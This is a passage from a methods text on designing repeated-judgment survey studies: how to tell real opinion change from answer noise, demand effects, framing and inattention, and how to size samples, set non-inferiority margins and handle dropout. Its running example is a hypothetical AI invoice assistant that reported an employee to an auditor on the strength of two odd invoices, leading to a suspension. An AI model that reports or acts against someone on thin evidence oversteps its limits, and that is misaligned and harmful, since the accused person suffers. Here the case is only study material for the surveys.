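Before anyone answers, the odds are 50 to 150, or 1 to 3. With those starting odds, the results are:

| Judgments before and after (k each) | Odds multiplied by, e = 0.10 | Probability of real change | Odds multiplied by, e = 0.20 | Probability of real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 75% | 4 | 57% |
| 2 | 81 | 96% | 16 | 84% |
| 3 | 729 | 99.6% | 64 | 96% |

A second judgment both before and after the information therefore removes most of the doubt about a person who answers consistently, but not everyone will. With an error rate of 0.10 and three judgments each time, only about 27 of the 50 people whose view changed would answer without any errors. If someone approves three times before the information and then disapproves, approves and disapproves after it, the probability that their view really changed is about 80%.

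Researchers have to collect repeated judgments both before and after the person reads the account. If they ask several more times only after noticing a reversal, they can rule out a slip in the second answer but not in the first. The person may have disapproved all along and approved by mistake the first time, so the probability of a real change stays below 92% however many times they disapprove after the account.

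Remembered answers make this evidence much weaker. If half the participants repeat their earlier answer within each session, two judgments on each side multiply the odds of a real change by about 15 instead of 81, and its probability is 83% instead of 96%. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) found that memory contributed half of the measured variance in repeated ratings when there was only one image to rate, but its effect was only about 10% with nine or more. This supports mixing the invoice assistant with a dozen other behaviours.

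People also differ in how carefully they answer, and these differences last. In data from a long-running American survey, *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* found that scores for response errors correlated at about 0.63 over four years and 0.55 over eight. Suppose half the participants have an error rate of 2% and the other half 20%, which gives almost the same baseline of 18%. If both groups are equally likely to change their view, two consistent judgments on each side multiply the odds by about 51, instead of 81, for a participant picked at random.

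The difference is larger for a known individual. After a single withdrawal of approval, the probability of a real change is 94% for a careful participant and 57% for a careless one. The other twelve behaviours give researchers some indication of which kind a participant is, if they are about as hard to judge and the account doesn't mention them. A careful participant would reverse on about one in 24 such behaviours, and a careless one on about one in three.

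## Testing whether understanding caused the change

An account can change someone's view without improving their understanding. Participants may disapprove after reading it because they think the researchers expect them to, because it uses harsh language, or because they spent longer thinking about the case. Some may take being given a second text as a sign that something went wrong. These effects would occur mainly in the informed group, so they would count towards the 16 points of excess reversals.

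The approval rate often shows the effect of these causes better than the reversal rate does, because most of them push people in one direction. In the informed group, 54 people withdrew their approval and 14 began to approve, so approval fell from 74% to 54%. Researchers then have to find out how much of that 20-point fall came from understanding the facts.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

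A demand effect occurs when participants work out what a study is looking for and answer accordingly. Someone who approves of the assistant, reads about thin evidence and a suspended employee, and then sees the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find.

Researchers can measure such effects by creating them on purpose. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) did this in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, with about 19,000 people and eleven standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. Some participants read that the researchers expected people to give (or work, or invest) more than they normally would, and others read the opposite. The average gap between the two groups was only 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the gap was not statistically significant. When the instructions instead said "You will do us a favor" by giving more or less,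 the average gap was 0.6 standard deviations, and in one task it was 1.06.

To convert these figures into rough approval rates, suppose attitudes to the invoice assistant follow a bell curve, with 74% of people above the line for approval. Moving everyone 0.13 standard deviations towards disapproval would lower approval to 70%, and moving everyone 0.6 would lower it to 52%. So a mild hint could explain about 4 of the 20 points, and an open request could explain all of them.

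The researchers could use the same method to test for demand by telling half the informed group that they expect the account to raise approval, and the other half that they expect it to lower approval. If approval falls well below 74% in both halves, demand is unlikely to explain the drop. This assumes that the hints are stronger than anything participants would have guessed for themselves, and that people don't deliberately do the opposite.

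In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) ran a similar check on five political experiments with more than 12,000 people. One tested whether people are more willing to allow a white supremacist rally after reading an article that stresses free speech. Telling participants the hypothesis did not make them more likely to confirm it. In some of the surveys, they also offered participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the payment increased the effect by 14 points in one experiment and about 5 in another. The payment made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company.

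Many participants may not have paid enough attention to help. Without being told the hypothesis, a third picked the right one from a list, and in the first survey stating it explicitly raised this share by only 14 to 19 points. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises the objection that this inattention is why demand effects didn't appear. If so, the result is less reassuring for the invoice study, which needs people to read closely. Mummolo and Peterson checked whether people who had guessed the purpose of one experiment responded more strongly in the next. The effect was 6 points larger for them, but the standard error was 4 points, so the difference could be chance.

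Participants in most survey experiments see only one version of the material, so they have to imagine the others to guess what the researchers are comparing. The informed group in the invoice study can guess this more easily because it sees both the short description and the fuller account. De Quidt and colleagues cite earlier researchers who expected stronger demand effects when the same people face several conditions.

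Evidence from moral judgments is more encouraging. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, one of which used a moral dilemma, and told some of the 2,254 participants what result the researchers expected. This information changed what participants believed about the study but not how they answered.

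*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, but the results varied widely. The predicted range for a new study runs from 0.46 standard deviations against the hypothesis to 0.89 in its favour. In the invoice example, the average shift would lower approval to about 67%, and a shift of 0.89 would lower it to about 40%.

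Experimenter demand is most likely to mislead when the real effect is zero. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (2024), Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues put strong pressure in opposite directions on the two groups they were comparing. The pressure could not cancel or reverse real effects, but in large online samples it did create effects where none existed. A 3-point fall in approval therefore deserves much more suspicion than a 20-point fall. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a 2026 review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

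*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) describes one such design, a disguised follow-up. A survey company invites the same people to a study that looks unrelated because it has a different consent form and opens with several questions on other topics. Participants who disapproved only to please the first researchers have little reason to do so again. In the invoice study, the third judgment, which tests whether changes last, could be collected this way.

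### Harsh words and selected facts

Whoever writes the account has to choose its wording as well as its facts. "Reported an employee on the basis of two odd invoices" and "alerted the auditor to two odd invoices" describe the same event, but the first sounds worse.

Most researchers who study such framing effects give each wording to a different group and compare the averages, which reveals little about how many people the wording affects. If 74% approve under one wording and 64% under the other, anywhere from 10% to 62% of people would answer differently under the two wordings. Partly for this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) showed the same people different versions in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They tested four types of moral framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

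But people also switch when the wording stays the same, so a study that shows them both versions needs its own repeat-only group.

The researchers could separate facts from wording in the invoice study by asking a critic and a defender of the assistant to each write an account. The two would first agree on a list of facts, which either could add to, and both accounts would have to include everything on the list. If the critic alone chose the facts, both accounts could be accurate and politely worded but still one-sided.

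If approval falls after the defender's account too, harsh wording can't be the whole explanation. The difference in approval after the two accounts measures how much the wording matters. Averaging the two results gives a fair estimate of the effect of the facts only if both authors slant their accounts equally, which nobody can guarantee.

### More time to think and more to read

Participants who read the fuller account spend several extra minutes on the case, and some might have disapproved after thinking that long about the short description alone. Researchers can test this with a reflection-only group, which rereads the short description and writes down arguments on both sides for as long as the informed group spends reading.

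Reflection alone seems to have little reliable effect. In the study of political opinions by Li and colleagues, writing alone added only 1 point to the share who changed sides. Paxton, Unger and Greene (2012) had some people solve puzzles with tempting wrong answers before judging moral dilemmas, to make them more reflective. They rated the actions as more acceptable than other participants did (3.77 against 3.25). *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* reports a 2019 repeat that found almost no difference (3.54 against 3.66). Both studies had fewer than 100 people, so a modest effect is still possible.

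A second text about the assistant can make readers suspicious, and the repeat-only group doesn't control for this because its text is unrelated. Another group could read equally long but irrelevant details about the same case, such as the company's invoice format and the assistant's software version. Haaland and colleagues call a comparison group that receives different information an active control. With an active control, the side effects of getting any information, such as closer attention or an emotional response, should be similar in both groups.

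With all these groups, the results might look like this:

| Before the second judgment | Approve at the second judgment |
|---|---|
| Read an unrelated text (repeat-only) | 74% |
| Reflected on the short description | 72% |
| Read irrelevant details about the case | 71% |
| Read the defender's account | 60% |
| Read the critic's account | 48% |

Here extra thought lowers approval by 2 points, and new text lowers it by 3. The relevant facts lower it by at least another 11 points, even when a sympathetic author presents them. Replacing the defender's wording with the critic's lowers it by 12 more. A researcher who used only the critic's account would have reported a 26-point effect of "information".

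### Does the change follow the facts?

Understanding should change people's judgments of the behaviour that the account describes, but not of unrelated behaviours. Participants in the invoice study already judge a dozen other behaviours, which can serve as controls. If the account lowers approval of the invoice assistant by 20 points and approval of an assistant that reschedules meetings by 5, about 5 of the 20 points may come from a worse mood or a general distrust of AI.

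The control behaviours need to be about as controversial as the main one. If 99% of people approve of a behaviour, mild distrust will hardly change their answers. The controls also need to be unrelated to the main behaviour. Someone who learns how little evidence the assistant had may reasonably reconsider a related case, such as an assistant that reports safety faults to a regulator. Controls don't detect every demand effect, since participants who want to please the researchers may change only the answer they think matters.

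Researchers can also vary how much people learn. If the account contains six relevant facts, different groups could read none, two, four or all six, with irrelevant details added to keep every version the same length. If approval then falls steadily from 71% to 54% as the number of facts rises, neither length nor reading time can explain the drop. Demand effects still could, because more damaging facts make it easier for participants to guess the study's purpose and answer accordingly.

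Changing a fact so that it supports the opposite judgment is more informative. One group could read that the assistant had found two odd invoices, and another that it had found forty with a forged signature. If approval falls in one group and rises in the other, the participants are responding to what the text says. This works for an invented case, but with a real incident the researchers would have to deceive one of the groups.

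A further test uses what participants believed before they read the account. Everyone first rates the strength of the assistant's evidence from 0 to 100, and rates it again afterwards. The gap is the rating that the account supports minus the person's first rating. Haaland and colleagues give this equation for the change in belief:

change = β₀ + β₁(informed × gap) + β₂ × informed + β₃ × gap

"Informed" is 1 for the informed group and 0 for the repeat-only group. The learning rate, β₁, is how far the account moves people from their first rating towards the one the facts support, as a share of the gap between the two. If the account supports a rating of 20 and someone first said 80, a learning rate of 0.4 predicts a fall of 24 points. Someone who first said 20 should hardly move, whereas harsh wording might affect both people equally. The β₃ term is necessary because people in the repeat-only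 group also drift towards the truth, for example by correcting a typing mistake.

New beliefs can fade quickly. In a study of recession forecasts that Haaland and colleagues cite, the learning rate was 0.32 at first and 0.13 two weeks later. Beliefs can also change without affecting attitudes. In another study, information about incomes made people 12 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had grown, but left their policy preferences largely unchanged. A participant may therefore understand the account and still approve of the assistant, so a low reversal rate is not evidence of misunderstanding.

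### Comprehension checks

To find out who understood the account, researchers can ask about its contents, such as what evidence the assistant had. They should ask after the second judgment, because asking earlier would draw people's attention to particular facts. The repeat-only group should answer too, to show how many people guess correctly.

Random assignment made the whole groups comparable, but the people who pass are not a random part of the informed group. Dropping everyone who fails would therefore mean that the comparison with the repeat-only group is no longer between randomly assigned groups.

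The earlier example had equal numbers of careful and careless participants, with error rates of 2% and 20% and a baseline reversal rate of 18%. If the account changes nobody's view, and all 100 careful readers but only 60 of the 100 careless ones pass the check, the 160 who pass will have a reversal rate of about 14%. Comparing them with the full repeat-only group would wrongly suggest that the account made judgments more stable.

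The bias can also go the other way. People who already distrust AI might read the account most closely, so dropping those who fail would make the account look more persuasive than it was. Comparing those who pass with those who fail is no better, because the two groups differed before they read anything.

Researchers can safely drop inattentive people with a check that everyone takes before random assignment, because the check removes the same kinds of people from both groups. Similarly, Mummolo and Peterson used people's guesses about one experiment to sort them for the next, because guesses about the same experiment could have depended on which version people had read.

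### Using assignment as an instrument

The effect of understanding can still be estimated if researchers keep everyone in the analysis. Economists call the method instrumental variables. The random assignment is the instrument, which means that it changes how many people understand but is unrelated to what they were like beforehand. Then

effect of understanding = difference in reversal rates ÷ difference in the share who understand

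If 80% of the informed group and nobody in the repeat-only group understands the relevant facts, the effect on reversals is 16/0.80, or 20 points. The effect on approval is 20/0.80, or 25 points. Both figures apply to people who understand the facts if they read the account and not otherwise, so they don't measure the effect on the 20% who didn't understand.

The calculation assumes that the account increases understanding and leaves no one understanding less than they would have without it. It also assumes that participants don't tell the other group what they read. These assumptions are plausible in the invoice study, although a long account occasionally confuses a reader.

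The hardest assumption to defend is that the account affects answers only through understanding. Demand, tone and extra thinking time all violate it. If harsh wording alone adds 6 points to everyone's reversal rate, the effect of understanding is (16 − 6)/0.80, or 12.5 points, and the formula overstates it by more than half. The estimate is therefore valid only if these rival causes are absent, which the instrument doesn't establish.

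Partial understanding creates a similar problem. Someone may fail the check but still learn that the evidence was weak and reverse their judgment for that reason. The formula attributes that reversal to those who passed. Haaland and colleagues add that information often changes several beliefs at once, so researchers may attribute the effect of one belief to another. Comparing the informed group with the group that read irrelevant details makes the main assumption more believable, because the two groups differ mostly in whether they received the relevant facts.

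### The reasons people give

Researchers could also ask people why they changed their answer. Many would probably mention the thin evidence, but people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody gave its position as a reason.

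People may even justify choices they didn't make, which psychologists call choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After some choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one", with a request to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page secretly showed the answer the participant had rejected.

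Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. This person was then shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% overstates how often people were truly fooled, because Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the justification explicitly mentioned it. Language models sorted the justifications, and Wu reports a manual check of the results:

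| Justification | Swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 18 |
| Drew on the swapped answer | 42 |
| Drew on the answer originally chosen | 69 |
| Too vague to tell | 71 |

Participants clearly defended the wrong answer in 21% of the swaps. In another 34.5%, they gave reasons that fitted their real choice, so they may have remembered it or noticed the swap without saying so. Nine people who had never objected described the trick when asked about it in a questionnaire afterwards.

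Participants in the invoice study would probably notice more swaps than Wu's participants, who noticed 9%. Wu cites earlier work in which people noticed 33% to 50% of swaps that involved their own moral and political attitudes. Wu's participants judged each pair only once, so their choice blindness doesn't show that their judgments were unstable.

Stated reasons can still suggest what to test. If most people who withdrew their approval blame the thin evidence, the researchers can remove any mention of it from some copies of the account. If just as many people who read those copies withdraw their approval, the thin evidence was not the main cause. Researchers should ask for reasons only after the last judgment, so that asking doesn't influence later judgments. Wu cites experiments in which people who were handed the wrong face as their choice later came to prefer it.

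### Should the later judgment count for more?

Even if the tests show that understanding caused most of the fall in approval, a developer still has to decide whether to train the assistant on people's first answers or their second.

The main argument for the second answer is that the first was about a different situation. A participant who approved because they assumed the evidence was strong never approved of acting on weak evidence. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in moral preferences, such as those from experience and reflection, from arbitrary ones, such as those from tiredness or lapses in attention. They think AI systems should follow only the legitimate changes, and they argue that people will trust a system less if it misses legitimate changes in their views.

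However, a later judgment can be better informed but less useful to the developer. The fuller account covers both the evidence the assistant had and what happened after the email. Someone may disapprove because the suspended employee turned out to be innocent, which is relevant to the harm done but which the assistant couldn't have known. If the developer wants to know how an assistant should act on the evidence available, this participant's first answer may be the better guide. Researchers could separate the effects of the evidence and the outcome by revealing the evidence before one judgment and the outcome before another.

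Giving priority to the latest answer also gives whoever writes the account more influence over the result. If a critic's wording can lower approval by 12 points more than a defender's, the developer can partly choose the result by choosing the author. It is also unclear when to stop presenting new accounts, since a third might reverse the judgment again. People who favour the later answer can reply that this is a reason to use balanced accounts, and that the author of the short description could have influenced approval too.

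Keswani and colleagues say that whether to follow the earlier preference, the later one, neither or some combination depends on why the preference changed. Training methods that give recent choices more weight suit legitimate change, while methods designed to withstand noisy answers suit arbitrary change. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of change has occurred to choose between them.

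They suggest either showing more cases to people whose views still seem unsettled, until their preferences form, or accepting those people's current preferences while pointing out the inconsistencies. In the invoice study, researchers could show participants both of their answers and ask which one they stand by. However, Wu's results suggest that people may defend whichever answer the screen presents as their choice. The researchers could instead present the arguments for approving and disapproving, without saying which answer the participant gave last.

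## How many participants and repeated ratings are needed

The invoice study has 200 people in each group, enough to detect a large effect of the fuller account but not a small one. Researchers should work out how many participants they need before recruiting. They usually use a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm in 5% of studies when the account has no effect, and aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they specify.

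Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two percentages. If r₀ is the repeat-only group's reversal rate and r₁ the informed group's, the number of people per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₀(1 − r₀) + r₁(1 − r₁)]/(r₁ − r₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 18% and 34%, n is 7.85 × 0.372/0.0256, or 115 after rounding up. A slightly different version of the formula, from *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), gives 117.

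Under the true-and-error model, the excess of reversals is s(1 − 2e)², where s is the real change and e the error rate. The number of people per group therefore depends on both:

| Real change (s) | e = 0.05 (baseline 9.5%) | e = 0.10 (baseline 18%) | e = 0.20 (baseline 32%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57 | 115 | 446 |
| 12.5% | 187 | 417 | 1,742 |
| 5% | 972 | 2,412 | 10,692 |

The last column is close to the 68% repeat agreement found for choices between AI answers.

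With 200 people per group and an error rate of 0.10, the invoice study has a 96% chance of detecting real change if 25% of people change their views, but only a 49% chance if 12.5% do and a 12% chance if 5% do. A significant result can also overstate the change. If the account really changed 5% of views, the true excess would be 3.2 points, but only an excess of about 8 points or more would be significant, so any significant excess would be at least about two and a half times the true one.

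### Noise costs twice

Doubling the error rate from 0.10 to 0.20 nearly quadruples the number of people needed to detect real change in 25% of them. The factor (1 − 2e)² falls from 0.64 to 0.36, so the same real change adds 9 percentage points to the reversal rate instead of 16, which multiplies the required sample by about 3.2. The higher baseline also makes both groups' rates more variable, which multiplies the required sample by another 1.2.

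Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, used a program to search the records of 2,512 hospital patients for conversations about the goals of their care. With perfect measurement, their trial could have detected a difference as small as 5.4 points between its two groups. The program would have found 82.5% of the patients who had such a conversation and correctly ruled one out for 89.2% of the others, and these errors raised the smallest detectable difference to 7.6 points. That outcome needs only one measurement per patient, whereas a reversal depends on two answers, either of which can be wrong, so the effect is multiplied by 1 − 2e twice.

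Researchers can sometimes use fewer participants by choosing a different measure. If they expect the account only to turn approvers into disapprovers, they can compare the share of each group that withdraws approval. In the invoice example, those shares are 27% and 9%, and detecting the difference takes 68 people per group instead of 115. This measure ignores people who change from disapproval to approval. Comparing the share of each group that approves at the second judgment takes 87 people per group, but it can miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

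### Detecting an effect and measuring it

A study that is just large enough to detect an effect gives only a rough estimate of its size. With 115 people per group, the 95% interval for the 16-point excess would run from about 5 to 27 points, and the interval for the share of people whose approval really changed would run from about 10% to 40%. Estimating that share to within 5 percentage points would take about 980 people per group.

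The extra groups that separate the effect of understanding from the effects of tone and reflection also need to be large. In the earlier example, 60% approved after the defender's account and 71% after irrelevant details about the case. Detecting that 11-point difference from second answers alone takes 290 people per group. Detecting the 2-point effect of reflection would take more than 7,700 per group, so most studies can rule out a large effect of reflection but not a small one.

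Checking whether the first question weakens the account's effect requires a similarly large sample. Detecting the 4-point difference in the earlier four-group example takes about 4,300 people in each group.

### Showing that approval survived

A non-significant result isn't enough to support a developer's claim that people still approve of the assistant once they know more. Suppose 9 of 50 people in the repeat-only group reverse their judgment and 14 of 50 in the informed group do. The difference is not significant (p = 0.23), but its 95% interval runs from −6 to 26 percentage points. With an error rate of 0.10, the account could have changed the views of anywhere from none to about 40% of people. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call reading such results as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

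The developer instead has to choose a margin, the largest rise in reversals that would not matter, and show that the true rise is smaller. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. With a one-sided 5% test, the developer can rule out a rise as large as the margin if the upper end of the 90% interval lies below it. If the account really has no effect, the number of people per group for 80% power is

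n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2r₀(1 − r₀)/margin²

With a baseline of 18%, this gives:

| Margin | Equivalent real change (e = 0.10) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16% | about 180 |
| 5 points | 8% | about 730 |
| 3 points | 5% | about 2,030 |

These numbers are too low if the account has even a small effect. With a 5-point margin and a true rise of 1 point in reversals, the study needs about 1,165 people per group. Tomek and colleagues describe an equivalence test, which is stricter because it also rules out a fall in reversals larger than the margin. That test needs about 1,010 people per group if there is no true difference.

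Noisy ratings make it easier to conclude that there is no effect. If every participant flipped a coin both times, about half of each group would reverse regardless of the account's content, and a large enough study would rule out any meaningful rise. The developer should therefore decide how much real change would matter and derive the margin from that. At an error rate of 0.20, a 5-point rise corresponds to real change in 14% of people, not 8%.

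A steady reversal rate doesn't prove that approval didn't fall either, because an account can turn many borderline approvers into disapprovers while barely raising reversals, so the developer needs to test approval as well. Ruling out a fall of more than 5 percentage points from 74% takes about 950 people per group if the analysis uses only the second answers, or about 680 if it also adjusts for the first.

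### Choosing the margin

*Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters, the same one researchers would use when looking for an effect. By that standard, a developer who would count a 5-point rise as a finding when testing a competitor's assistant can't dismiss a 5-point rise when testing its own. Medical practice offers only loose guidance on the size of the margin. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found that, among trials with a margin in percentage points, the median was 8 and the middle half fell between 3 and 10.

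The baseline matters too. An increase of 5 points is modest from a baseline of 18%, but from 2% it more than triples the number of reversals. Researchers may not know the baseline when they choose the margin. Quartagno, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials*, describe a trial that compared oral with intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients and would have accepted 10% with the oral drugs. When the overall failure rate turned out to be 12.5%, they decided to accept up to 20%, which widened the margin from 5 points to 7.5.

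That may have been a sensible medical judgment, but choosing a margin after seeing the data makes a false claim of success more likely. Quartagno and colleagues recommend choosing a margin for each possible baseline in advance. One of their rules holds constant the difference between the arcsines of the square roots of the two rates. If the margin is 5 points at a baseline of 18%, this rule gives about 2 points at 2% and 6 points at 32%. They also suggest a slightly stricter significance test when the margin depends on the observed baseline.

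### Several behaviours per person

Researchers can get more data from each participant by writing fuller accounts of several behaviours. If 200 people in each group judge 12 behaviours twice, each group provides 2,400 pairs of answers. But these pairs carry less information than 2,400 independent pairs would, because careless people tend to reverse their answers on more behaviours than careful people do.

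The design effect measures how much this matters. If each person judges m behaviours and two reversals by the same person have correlation ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent pairs. With 12 behaviours and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.55, so the 2,400 pairs are equivalent to about 1,550 independent ones. Even a small correlation matters when groups of ratings are large. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) had 48 ratings for each medical question and assumed a correlation of 0.05, which gives a design effect of 3.35. Its 480 ratings would then be equivalent to about 143 independent ones.

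The correlation for reversals is uncertain. The spread of reversals across people in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of sacrificial dilemmas suggests about 0.03. If half of the participants had an error rate of 2% and half had 20%, as in an earlier example, it would be about 0.13. Each person's answers could then provide no more information than about eight independent pairs (1/0.13), however many behaviours that person judged.

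AI researchers often ignore which ratings came from the same people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two AI models using real ratings of social media comments. In the original data, each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments. Finding a significant difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation left out the batches, but 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together.

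Behaviours differ as well as people. An account of thin evidence may change many views about the invoice assistant, while an account of a scheduling error changes few about a calendar assistant. A mixed-effects model can allow for both kinds of difference:

log-odds of a reversal = β₀ + β₁ × informed + person + behaviour + (behaviour × informed)

As before, "informed" is 1 or 0 depending on the group, and β₁ is the average effect of the accounts on the log-odds. The "person" and "behaviour" terms allow the odds of a reversal to vary between people and between behaviours. The last term allows the account's effect to vary between behaviours. Without it, the researchers can draw conclusions about the 12 behaviours they chose but not about similar behaviours in general.

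### Estimating power by simulation

No simple formula gives the power of most models like this. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, recommend simulating the study many times and counting how often it succeeds. For the invoice study, the procedure would be:

1. Choose the error rate, the smallest real change worth detecting, how much people and behaviours differ, and how many participants will drop out.
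2. Generate a true view for each simulated person, change some views in the informed group, and add random errors to get two answers per behaviour. Remove the dropouts.
3. Run the planned analysis on these answers and record whether the effect is significant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Change the number of people or behaviours and repeat until the power reaches 80%.

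*A power analysis framework*, a paper on experiments in controlling disease-carrying insects, reports that 1,000 simulated studies estimate power to within about 2.5 percentage points when the true power is 80%. The researchers should also run the simulation with no real change, in which case about 5% of the results should be significant. That share would rise to about 12% if the analysis wrongly treated 12 answers from each person as independent when their correlation was 0.05.

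Kumle and colleagues advise basing power calculations on the smallest effect of interest, because published estimates are often too large. They also advise against calculating power from a study's own results, since this adds no information beyond the p-value.

### More people, more behaviours or more repeats

Whether to add people, behaviours or repeated questions depends on what the researchers want to generalise about. For the average effect across many behaviours, the uncertainty has two parts:

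variance ≈ (variance between behaviours)/m + (noise variance × design effect)/(n × m)

Recruiting more people (n) reduces only the second part. Suppose real change averages 25% but varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, the correlation between a person's reversals is 0.05, and the researchers know that the error rate is 0.10. The 95% margin of error for average real change is then roughly:

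| People per group | Behaviours | Times asked per session | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | ±28 points |
| 200 | 12 | 1 | ±8.5 points |
| 400 | 12 | 1 | ±7.8 points |
| 200 | 12 | 3 | ±7.6 points |
| 200 | 24 | 1 | ±6.4 points |

Doubling the number of behaviours helps much more than doubling the number of people, but it also means each participant has to read twice as many accounts and may get tired.

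If the invoice assistant is the only behaviour of interest, the differences between behaviours don't matter, and repeated questions become more useful. Suppose researchers ask three times per session and take the majority answer. An error rate of 0.10 then falls to 0.028, and detecting real change in 25% of people takes 40 people per group instead of 115. The total number of answers hardly changes, because each person gives six instead of two. Repeats help most when ratings are noisy. At an error rate of 0.20, the study needs 121 people instead of 446, and fewer answers in total.

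Repeating ratings within a session helps less when people remember their first answer. At an error rate of 0.10, the study needs 68 people per group rather than 40 if half the participants repeat their first answer within each session.

Additional repeats also help less and less. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) shows that repeats reduce the variation within each person's answers but not the differences between people. In a gambling task that 504 people had completed, increasing the choices per person from 5 to 40 reduced the number of people needed from 400 to 200. Going from 40 to 100 choices helped very little. The participants were also learning during the task, so their later choices weren't true repeats of the earlier ones.

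In research on evaluating AI models, by contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each can give more reproducible results. But that study measured how reliably human ratings can separate two AI models, not how much an effect varies between behaviours. The best split between items and ratings per item also depends on the measure. In Pandita and colleagues' simulation with batches, one rating per comment was enough to compare accuracy against the most common label, while measures that used the whole spread of ratings did best with 4 to 40 ratings per comment.

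### Allowing for people who leave

All these numbers include only people whose answers are analyzed. If a share d of participants will drop out, researchers need to recruit n/(1 − d) people to end up with n. With 20% dropout, they need to recruit 144 people per group to end up with 115.

Dropout can be far higher than this when a study has several sessions. In Keswani and colleagues' study of kidney allocation, 1,410 people took part and 1,227 remained after attention checks. Only 404 of them completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. At that rate, an invoice study with three sessions would have to recruit about 800 people to finish with 115 in each of two groups. Dropout should be lower with two sessions, or with shorter sessions than the kidney study's, which took about 22 minutes each.

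Recruiting more people restores power but doesn't remove bias. Suppose the account has no effect, but 10% of the informed group leave while reading it, and all of them would have kept their first answer. The informed group's reversal rate then appears to be 20% instead of 18%. With 200 people assigned to each group, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 8%. With 2,400, it rises to about 40%, because a larger study measures the biased figure more precisely. Cook and Zea (2019), in *Missing data and sensitivity analysis for binary data*, likewise find that missing answers do more harm as the sample grows. They recommend checking how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the people who left.

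### Planning from a pilot

Researchers with no baseline for the behaviour they study can run a small pilot with a repeat-only group. If 18% of 200 people reverse, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points, so the true baseline could plausibly be from 13% to 23%. If errors cause all of these reversals, detecting real change in 25% of people requires 76 people per group at the lower baseline and 177 at the upper one. Planning for the upper end is safer, because a study with 115 people per group would have only 62% power if the true baseline were 23%. Tavernier and Giraudeau (2015), in *Sample Size Calculation*, used simulated trials and found that a wrong assumption about the control group's rate can greatly affect a trial's power.

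Very small retests are almost useless for this purpose. After allowing for clustering, the interval for repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was 54% to 80%. Under the same model, an invoice study with baseline agreement in that range could need from 136 to nearly 10,000 people per group.

A pilot is an even worse guide to the size of the effect. Suppose the true excess is 16 points, but a pilot with 50 people per group shows 24, which is within the normal range of chance. The formula would then give a sample size of 54 people per group, and the main study would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the true excess. Naqvi and colleagues recommend using pilots to estimate variability, recruitment and dropout, and basing the effect size on earlier evidence and on what would matter in practice.

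### What to fix in advance

Researchers can preregister a study by publishing the plan before they collect the data. The plan should define a reversal, because the definition can change the baseline considerably. For the sacrificial dilemmas, counting moves onto or off "neither" as reversals would raise the rate from 14% to 25%. If researchers can choose the definition after seeing the results, or choose between reversals, withdrawals and overall approval as the outcome, they have several chances to find a significant difference. The plan should therefore also name one main outcome and the test for it.

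Researchers should also state in the plan whom they will exclude, and apply every exclusion before random assignment where possible. Keswani and colleagues removed answers with response times more than two standard deviations from the mean. In the invoice study, such a rule could remove more people from the informed group because they have more to think about. The plan should also set a range for the interval between the judgments, such as six to nine days, and a rule for people who return late.

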